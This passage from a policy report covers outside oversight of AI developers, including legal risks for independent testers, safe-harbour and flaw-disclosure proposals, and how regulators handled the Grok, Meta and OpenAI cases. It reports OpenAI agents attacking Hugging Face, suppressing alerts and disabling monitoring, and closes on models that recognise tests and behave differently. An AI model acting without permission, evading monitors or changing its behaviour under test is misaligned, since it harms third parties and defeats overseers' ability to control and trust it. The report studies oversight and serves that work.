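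*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, the other original sponsor, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when bills that have not passed lapse and sponsors must reintroduce them.

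The main change concerns state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that more protective state laws would survive under Trahan's revised summary, released on November 19. She had not yet published the full text. A state could then give outside monitors the researcher access or the protection for testers that the federal bill omits.

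Trade groups want one national standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned at a debate that inconsistent state rules would burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's audits, which apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

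A rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, is less advanced. Three representatives published an outline of it on the same day in November and were still asking for comments on the text. The bill would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

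| Rule | Who chooses the outsider | Who sees the findings | What independent researchers and journalists gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40, internal data | A national regulator approves the researcher | Everyone, because the researcher must publish | Data for academics, but little for commercial newsrooms |
| Article 40, public data | The company, applying legal criteria | The researcher decides | Data for nonprofits as well as academics |
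| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Free model access for the evaluators chosen |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Officials and the public, with redactions; Commerce also gets the full text | A redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Officials in full, the public with redactions | A redacted report, and possible subcontracts for specialists |

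### How the law exposes uninvited testers

People who test a public chatbot on their own initiative face three kinds of legal risk in the United States.

The most common legal obstacle to outside testing is contractual. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to extract answers automatically or bypass its safeguards, and a company can close an account without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had donated. Facebook said that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to do so, but the commission publicly contradicted this.

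A breach of contract can also be expensive. Terms that X introduced in November 2024 set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million posts in 24 hours in breach of the rules. A researcher who collected ten million posts in a day would owe $150,000 under this formula, whether or not the collection harmed anyone.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, creates a second risk. It prohibits access to a computer "without authorization" and allows both prosecution and private lawsuits, though courts have narrowed it. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the Act by creating fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, even if the sites' terms banned this. The following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to use part of a computer system does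 not violate the Act merely by using that part for an improper purpose. It is less clear whether someone violates the Act by opening a new account after a ban or getting around a technical barrier.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy does not stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

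Copyright law adds a third risk, because it prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, and in 2024 supporters of AI research asked for another that would let people bypass a model's safeguards to look for bias and similar faults. The Librarian of Congress refused on the advice of the Copyright Office, which found that most of the obstacles the supporters described, such as account bans, came from the platforms' control over their own services. The refusal left researchers uncertain whether a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) could break this law.

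### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit whose head the US government later tried to exclude from the country. The group had claimed in reports that hate speech was spreading on X under Musk's ownership. X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars in revenue, for which it sought damages.

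X sued the group, claiming that it had broken X's terms by collecting posts automatically and had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using someone else's login for Brandwatch, a service that analyses data from X. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X was mainly trying to punish the group for its speech. He ruled that X could not avoid the tests for defamation by using a contract claim to recover money it had lost because of what the reports said. The hacking claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the Act covers, such as damage to a computer system. Breyer also relied on a California law that lets courts quickly reject lawsuits aimed at public speech. X appealed.

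The ruling gives outside monitors some protection from companies that use contract law to punish criticism. It does not establish a right to collect data against a company's wishes. A developer that could show direct damage to its systems would have a stronger case. Most states' laws also differ from California's, so a group facing a similar suit elsewhere might spend much longer in court.

A lawsuit can deter research even if the company loses. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which Reuters reported in November 2023, researchers described more than 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, suspended or changed. Many feared being sued. X had also begun to charge high prices for data it once gave away, so the survey cannot show how much of the disruption was due to the legal threat.

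### The safe-harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed legal protection for researchers who test AI systems. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some AI companies had already promised not to sue people who looked for security holes, but these promises generally did not cover research on bias, dangerous advice and other harms. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

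A safe harbour for outside testers has two parts, one legal and one technical. In the legal part, an AI company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Those rules could require testers to stay within an agreed scope, protect users' privacy, avoid damaging the service and report what they find. In the technical part, the company also protects these researchers from losing their accounts. To do this fairly, it could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, and give anyone it suspends an explanation and an independent appeal.

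One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers, since both would send much the same prompt when asking a model how to make a nerve agent. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise protects only people who follow the rules, so a company could still sue someone who used or spread the dangerous answer. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine what the person did afterwards, but less well for account bans, which a company must often decide on before any harm occurs.

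A simple example shows why advance approval helps. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts for dangerous prompts, 100 of them belong to real researchers, and everyone appeals. If reviewers correctly accept 90% of the researchers and wrongly accept 5% of the 900 others, they will restore 90 researchers' accounts and 45 others, so a third of the restored accounts will be mistakes. A university that already knows its staff would make fewer errors. But advance approval favours people with institutional ties, and an independent user who discovers a serious fault by accident may have none.

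A voluntary safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor or another company can still act against a tester. The developer can also rewrite its terms later. The Federation of American Scientists has therefore published a proposal for Congress to protect research on generative AI by law, as part of a bill on access to social media data. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators in their advice to California in June 2025. Three months later, the state passed SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers but not outside testers.

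### Reporting flaws to everyone who needs to know

Protection from punishment is of limited use to testers who have nowhere to report their findings. At the 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker covered, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software security had settled rules about whom to tell and when, but that when he found flaws in AI, he just wrote a paper and posted it online. A flaw in a model sold through an API also affects every business that has built a product on it, and a researcher may not know who those businesses are.

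Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for "coordinated flaw disclosure" at the same workshop, adapting the established process for disclosing software bugs. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of what each model is meant to do, so that people could agree on what counts as a flaw. Automated checks would help verify reports, an adjudication process would settle disputes, and the scope would widen as people found new uses for the model.

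*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned these ideas into three recommendations. Testers would submit reports in a standard form and follow shared rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to other developers and businesses that the flaw might affect, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

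Such a centre could also give a regulator one place to look for patterns. It would have to protect the reports, since a shared list of jailbreaks that still work would be useful to attackers. Developers might receive many trivial or mistaken reports and would need staff to sort them.

### What developers have adopted

In the broadest promise so far, signatories of the EU Code of Practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after release. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, but they protect only evaluators the developer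 has accepted.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its clients can adopt. It covers AI behaviour as well as conventional security holes. Testers have to check whether a company has adopted it and for which products.

Some reward schemes restrict what testers can publish. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that defeated the biological safeguards in ChatGPT's agent. Applicants had to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the answers and their findings. Secrecy is reasonable for a method that could help someone build a weapon, but it also means that OpenAI can learn of a serious weakness from an outsider while regulators and the public do not, unless the company tells them or the law requires it to.

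## How regulators act, or fail to act, on outside findings

Officials do not have to act on a published finding. Someone has to bring it to an authority with power over the company, and staff there have to decide to pursue it over other work. They usually need to confirm the facts themselves, because a leaked document or a researcher's measurements may not satisfy a court. The authority then needs a remedy the law allows. In the Volkswagen case, about 16 months passed between the engineers' report and the formal notice of violation.

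In their review of AI audits, Birhane and colleagues distinguish measuring a system's faults from holding anyone responsible for them. Many audits, including many academic studies, stop at measurement.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues looked at the institutions that receive audits. They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. They recommended a national incident reporting system to help auditors choose what to examine. They also argued that an audit needs consequences, such as publishing the result and making the company correct any faults it finds.

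### Channels for alerts and complaints

The European Union's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts, appointed by the European Commission, send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office. The panel may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can use information it has gathered itself and can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

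An alert does not automatically start a case, but the Commission may respond by demanding information, testing the model or appointing independent experts to test it. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An outside evaluator who discovers a danger cannot issue an alert and would have to persuade the panel to issue one. The Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, which suits complaints about finished products such as hiring programs. But only "downstream providers", the companies that build products on a model, have an express right to complain about it to the AI Office. These companies may notice faults the public cannot see,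 but they depend on the developer for service and may not want a dispute.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Whoever files a report must explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of a model, which an outsider may have no way of knowing. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

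That office cannot punish anyone, and the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A report from the public may therefore have to go from that office to the attorney general before anyone can seek a penalty.

Outsiders can also report directly to California's attorney general. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Rob Bonta invited anyone with information about AI security incidents to use his department's online reporting page. This route creates no duty to reply, but it has no narrow definition of an incident, so it could take reports of bias or dangerous advice that SB 53's channel would exclude.

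### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers in the city that use automated tools to help choose candidates. Since July 2023 they have had to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waits for complaints and received only two in about two years.

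Rejected applicants have little basis for a complaint because they cannot tell from a rejection letter that software ranked their applications. Even people who suspected a violation had trouble reporting it. When State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, about three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

The auditors published their report in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

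A lack of complaints cannot explain the difference between 17 and one, because the department had looked at these companies and missed problems that other officials could see. More tips from outsiders would have been of limited use to staff who could not judge a bias audit.

Outsiders had already tried to check compliance. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) sent student investigators to the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might therefore be breaking the law or might not be covered by it, and the students could not tell which without seeing how the company made its decisions.

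The department could have asked, but 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the Comptroller's announcement, reports that the department itself had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and kept incomplete records, and that it has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' 13 recommendations.

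The Comptroller is a public official, so his auditors were not outside monitors. They had a right to inspect the department's files, and no journalist or watchdog group could have compared the two sets of reviews without that right.

### Grok's sexualised images

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in underwear or bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so anyone on X could see the evidence. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected about 20,000 of Grok's images from the week up to January 1 and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing.

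Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. The European Commission followed on January 26. California also opened an investigation that month.

The best-known measurement came after the British case had begun. On January 22 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It reached the estimate by classifying a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images.

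The estimate for children therefore depends on roughly 100 pictures in the sample. Chance alone could move that count by about 20 in either direction, which gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000 images. That range assumes the group judged every subject's age correctly, which is hard to do with AI-generated images. The group also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so its total of 3 million includes many images that may have been lawful.

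British and European law both require a platform to assess the risk of illegal content before it makes a major change to its service, and to take suitable steps to reduce that risk. Neither sets a maximum number of such images, so even a perfect count would not have settled either case. Outsiders could show what Grok produced, but not whether X had assessed the feature before introducing it. Regulators can demand the records of any such assessment.

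X changed the product while the investigations were under way, before any regulator had ruled against it. On January 9 it limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers, and the following week it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The prospect of an investigation probably contributed, but X also faced public anger and threats of a ban from several governments, so the effect of any one authority is hard to isolate.

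Ofcom's case also exposed a gap in its powers. The Online Safety Act covers what people share on X, but Ofcom said that the way the Act applies to chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app, which uses the same model.

### Official responses to the Meta guidelines

Meta confirmed that the guidelines Reuters published in August 2025 were genuine, so officials did not have to test its chatbots before acting. Senator Josh Hawley demanded Meta's records the day after the report. Later that month, California Attorney General Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to Meta and 11 other AI companies, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. They warned that states were watching how the companies wrote their safety policies and that the companies owed legal duties to children who used their products. In September,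 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected young users.

None of these steps was a penalty. The attorneys general could use a letter to warn, but not to punish. The commission used its power to compel answers for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. By then Meta had removed the passages about children.

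The report showed what Meta had permitted, but to punish the company, an authority also had to identify a law that Meta's guidelines had broken. California has since passed SB 1119, a law on children's safety with companion chatbots, which had not taken effect when Bonta mentioned it in October 2026. Such a law can govern later conduct, but it would not normally let officials punish a company for what it did the year before.

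Press reports have contributed to more forceful action elsewhere. The Iowa Attorney General's Office cites New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles about users' delusions in a document on chatbot harms, along with a medical case report of bromide poisoning linked to AI advice. The document also lists conversations that parents had reported publicly. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These states accuse the company of endangering children, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

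### The Midas Project's allegation under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about six weeks. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting outside its instructions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

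OpenAI disputed this, and a spokesperson said in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026) that the company was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the framework required these safeguards only when a model could also work independently over long periods, and said it had no evidence that this one could. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

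The complaint was in a form officials could use. It identified a company, a product, a legal duty and the sentence in OpenAI's framework that the company had allegedly broken, and anyone could check it against published documents. But OpenAI had written that sentence, so California would have had to decide what the company meant by its own promise. Gujarat's pollution board had an easier task because it could compare a reading with a limit that the factory had no part in setting.

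The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but did not say it would investigate. It does not appear to have announced any finding on the allegation since. Its silence could mean that it agreed with OpenAI, that it had more urgent work or that it was still investigating.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company's agents had acted without permission. No authority had previously taken a case about the internal use of frontier models this far. By then, Hugging Face, journalists, outside evaluators and OpenAI had published evidence.

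Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own agents were responsible. On July 24 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had failed to notice for a week. By August 4 a group of state attorneys general had written to OpenAI about its failure to check that its test environment was isolated. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), links to the Reuters story and to a report by the technology site Tom's Hardware. California announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued 47 days later.

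The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight. Much of the evidence came from outside the state's own inquiry, as the table shows.

| Allegation | Where the information came from |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face lasted days and involved hundreds of agents | Matches figures from Hugging Face and from METR, whose investigation used OpenAI's records |
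| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's own report, published in October |
| OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring it had promised | OpenAI's published safety framework, compared with what happened |
| Rapid progress in AI could soon cause a catastrophic loss of control | A statement by current and former OpenAI employees |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office |

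Only the last of these clearly depended on the state's inquiry. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. The state obtained it through an official demand, after months of journalism and an on-site investigation had not uncovered it.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents were cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. But Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could lead readers to assume that the others were similar.

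California says it could not find out more because OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. According to the state, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. Its spokesman also said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

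If the state's account is right, it learned less about the attack from its subpoena than OpenAI had voluntarily told METR. The lawsuit may get it more, because each side in a case can ask the court to make the other produce documents and answer questions under oath. New Mexico obtained the emails of Meta's safety staff this way. A state can sue on the public evidence and use the case to get the rest, although it risks losing if the private records do not support its allegations.

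#### Why the state did not rely on the new AI law

California based its case on two older, more general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to stop conduct that harms a whole community. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI has since called for a stronger version of SB 53.

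General laws let officials act on harms that legislators did not foresee, but they give courts little guidance on AI. A judge would have to decide how much monitoring a developer owes the public without the equivalent of an emission limit to apply. The state has eased this problem by relying partly on OpenAI's own promises. If a company claims to monitor its agents continuously and does not, a court can find the claim misleading without deciding how much monitoring would have been enough.

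The fines available are small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total would be higher if the court instead counted, say, every misleading statement as a separate violation. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct and an order to change how the company operates, either of which could cost OpenAI far more. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

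#### A private lawsuit four days earlier

On November 12, without waiting for the attorney general, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news stories for many of its central facts, including reports that AI agents tried to hack a university library, gained access to an Australian health database and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

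The nonprofits are asking for a court order, not fines. Unlike the state, private parties can sue under this law only if the unfair practice cost them money or property. A watchdog group that has only spotted a danger would struggle to show such a loss. If the nonprofits can show one, they could pursue four companies that California has not sued over these incidents. Otherwise, outsiders with this kind of evidence will have to depend more on the attorney general's priorities.

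### Comparing the cases

| | New York City | Grok | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | State auditors, after students had found few published audits | Users, journalists and nonprofits | Reuters | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, METR and others |
| What reached the authority | Two complaints | Public images and counts of them | A leaked document that Meta confirmed | Public reports and news stories |
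| What the authority could add | Inspection of employers' records | X's risk assessments | Compulsory answers from the company | The figure of more than 80 incidents |
| Time before a major official step | 29 months from enforcement to the audit | About two weeks in Britain and four in the EU | About four weeks | About four months to a lawsuit |
| What changed | The department promised reforms | X restricted the feature | Meta removed passages before officials acted | The lawsuit is pending |

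The times in the table suggest that officials can respond within weeks when a problem is easy to see and explain. Officials do not need an expert to interpret a picture of an undressed child or a sentence approving flirtation with a child. The times do not show that Ofcom was more efficient than California, because opening an investigation takes much less evidence than suing.

Amengual's two variables fit the New York City case well. The department had neither a routine tie to an outside group nor enough staff who could do the work, so he would expect very little enforcement. An alliance with a job-seekers' organisation might have brought in more complaints, but the department would also have needed people able to assess them.

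Amengual's scheme fits the Grok and Meta cases less well. Reuters and the nonprofits influenced officials mainly by publishing, and there is no sign that they cooperated with them daily, as Argentine unions did with inspectors. Amengual would call this pressure, and he found that newspaper coverage of children's deaths did little to bring inspectors to Córdoba's brick kilns. In the Grok and Meta cases, publicity was enough to start official inquiries. The authorities involved had lawyers, legal powers and staff, as the Chinese environmental bureaus did when they answered complaints on Weibo. It is uncertain whether publicity can also lead to a penalty, because an investigation may continue long after newspapers stop covering it.

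Amengual's framework does not cover California's position in the OpenAI case, where the state knew which company to investigate but could not see inside it. Amengual's inspectors had a legal right to enter a workplace, and a union helped them choose the right one and get there. California's subpoena to OpenAI produced little. METR's investigators had seen more than any other outsiders, but their working relationship was with OpenAI, and they had agreed in advance not to examine whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which is the main question in the state's lawsuit.

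## Where the comparison with pollution control fails

So far, outside monitors have achieved more measurable results against polluters than against AI developers. That may be because AI oversight is young, or because an AI system is harder to monitor from outside than a factory. How much regulators can learn from the pollution studies depends on which explanation is right.

### The case for the comparison

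AI and pollution can both spread small harms across many people, and in both cases the company usually knows more than the state about what it releases. Smuha (2021) bases a legal argument on these similarities in *Beyond the individual*. She distinguishes harm to a person or group from harm to society as a whole. If police use a facial recognition system biased against people of colour, the system wrongs the people it misidentifies and also damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

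Most legal remedies require someone who was personally harmed to go to court. Smuha gives three reasons why this leaves society's interests unprotected. People may not know about the harm, which she calls the "knowledge gap problem". The harm to each person may be too small to justify a lawsuit. People may also have consented in exchange for a service, even though some of the harm falls on others. Pollution raises similar difficulties, and it too can build up slowly from many separate acts.

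European environmental law lets the public intervene without proving personal harm. Smuha recommends AI versions of three of its mechanisms:

- **Impact assessment.** Authorities assess a project's likely effects before approving it, and the public can comment.
- **Public monitoring.** The European Environment Agency gathers and publishes independent information.
- **Procedural rights.** Members of the public have rights to information, participation and access to the courts.

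Smuha models the procedural rights on the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement signed in 1998. The convention lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on decisions that affect the environment, and challenge decisions that break environmental law. Under Smuha's proposals, a government office that wanted to use AI in its decisions would publish an assessment of the system and invite comments before buying it. Independent auditors could examine the system once it was in use.

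The Convention is a better model for governments' own AI systems than for those of frontier developers. Its right to information covers what public authorities hold, but most evidence about a frontier model is in the developer's files. Smuha suggests exploring similar rights against private companies whose systems have become part of public life, while respecting trade secrets. Compliance with the Convention has also been mixed. In 2017 the UN committee that oversees it concluded that the European Union had not fully complied with the Convention's rules on access to justice.

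More recent writers compare AI to particular pollutants. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recalls that around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses of PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, to liver enlargement in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. By then the chemicals were in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* emphasises how hard it is to remove a material once industries use it widely. Both comparisons support early outside scrutiny, because a company may be the first to discover a harm and may have reasons to hide it.

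### Sampling what leaves the site

Smoke and waste water leave a factory, so a neighbour can sample them without permission. A chatbot conversation normally stays between the user and the company, and a model used internally may produce nothing an outsider can see.

Some AI output is visible, however. Grok posted its images publicly, users can donate their chat histories, and Hugging Face could study the attack on its own systems. The volunteers in the Chinese experiment relied on published readings from the plants' own instruments and didn't collect samples either.

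AI developers already have similar instruments. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring that the company applies to its internal use of its models. Probes read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer checks what agents do, and other automated systems investigate before staff respond. A law could require developers to report how many alerts such systems raise and what caused them. Developers would still run the monitors and decide what counts as an alert, so outsiders would need to test the monitors, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

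Conversations with AI systems are harder to open to inspection than chimney gas because they can contain users' secrets. Regulators could ask for aggregate figures, or let approved researchers study anonymised samples. The law could open much of the internal use of AI systems to inspection, but outsiders will probably never be able to sample private conversations as freely as they sample air.

### Units and legal limits

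Inspectors can measure the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust and compare the figure with a legal limit, but manipulation and damage to democracy have no agreed unit of measurement. Smuha acknowledges this weakness in her analogy, noting that AI's harms to society are less tangible than an oil spill. She suggests breaking abstract interests into parts that researchers can score, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index.

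Pollution limits were also controversial when regulators first set them. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how American agencies in the 1970s produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different statistical assumptions. One of the hardest questions was how to infer the danger of a small dose from experiments with large ones.

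Suppose a dose of 100 units causes ten extra cancers per thousand people. If risk is proportional to dose, one unit causes 0.1 per thousand, or 100 in a population of a million. If doses below some threshold are harmless and one unit is below it, that unit causes none. Radiation limits in the United States have relied on the proportional model since the 1950s, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider it.

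A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report recommended separating the scientific question from the political one. Scientists would estimate the harm and their uncertainty about it, and officials would then decide how much risk to accept. This could work for some AI harms. For example, auditors could measure how often a hiring tool rejects equally qualified men and women, and legislators could decide how large a difference to allow.

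Monitoring modelled on pollution control would not work for every AI harm. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can measure bias or show that a model has a given ability. But such tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

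New laws could set limits on bias and errors. To limit hidden objectives, regulators also need a reliable way to measure them, which will probably require better methods of examining a model's internals.

### Models that change overnight

A factory's equipment may stay the same for years, so last month's pollution reading helps predict next month's. A developer can replace an AI model overnight, and even a small adjustment can make it much safer or more dangerous. In the tests of ChatGPT-5 through its API, for example, the model's replies to users with delusions went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful in about two months.

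Polluters can also change their behaviour quickly. Some Chinese plants switched off their pollution controls to save energy, and Zou found dirtier air in American cities when official monitors were off. Continuous measurement can catch such changes. For AI, outsiders could repeat a fixed set of tests every day or week and look for sudden shifts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents one tool for this.

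The law could remove much of the remaining difficulty by requiring developers to label every version, announce changes and keep old versions available to auditors for a fixed period. Outsiders would still have to pay for repeated testing, and they might not run enough trials to find a rare failure before the developer replaced the version.

### Models that recognise a test

Like Volkswagen's software, an AI model with evaluation awareness can detect a test and may behave differently during it.

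In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model which were which and scored it from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model would rank the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

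Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The records of real use came from public sources, so they may not resemble a company's ordinary traffic.

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, and the rates vary widely. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one safety evaluation. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned this less than 5% of the time in every condition. But Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the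 American level in a few months. These counts are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness distorts a test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight models (models whose weights are public). Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in a safety test. In another experiment, models trained on documents about test design appeared safer in tests without ever mentioning the tests.

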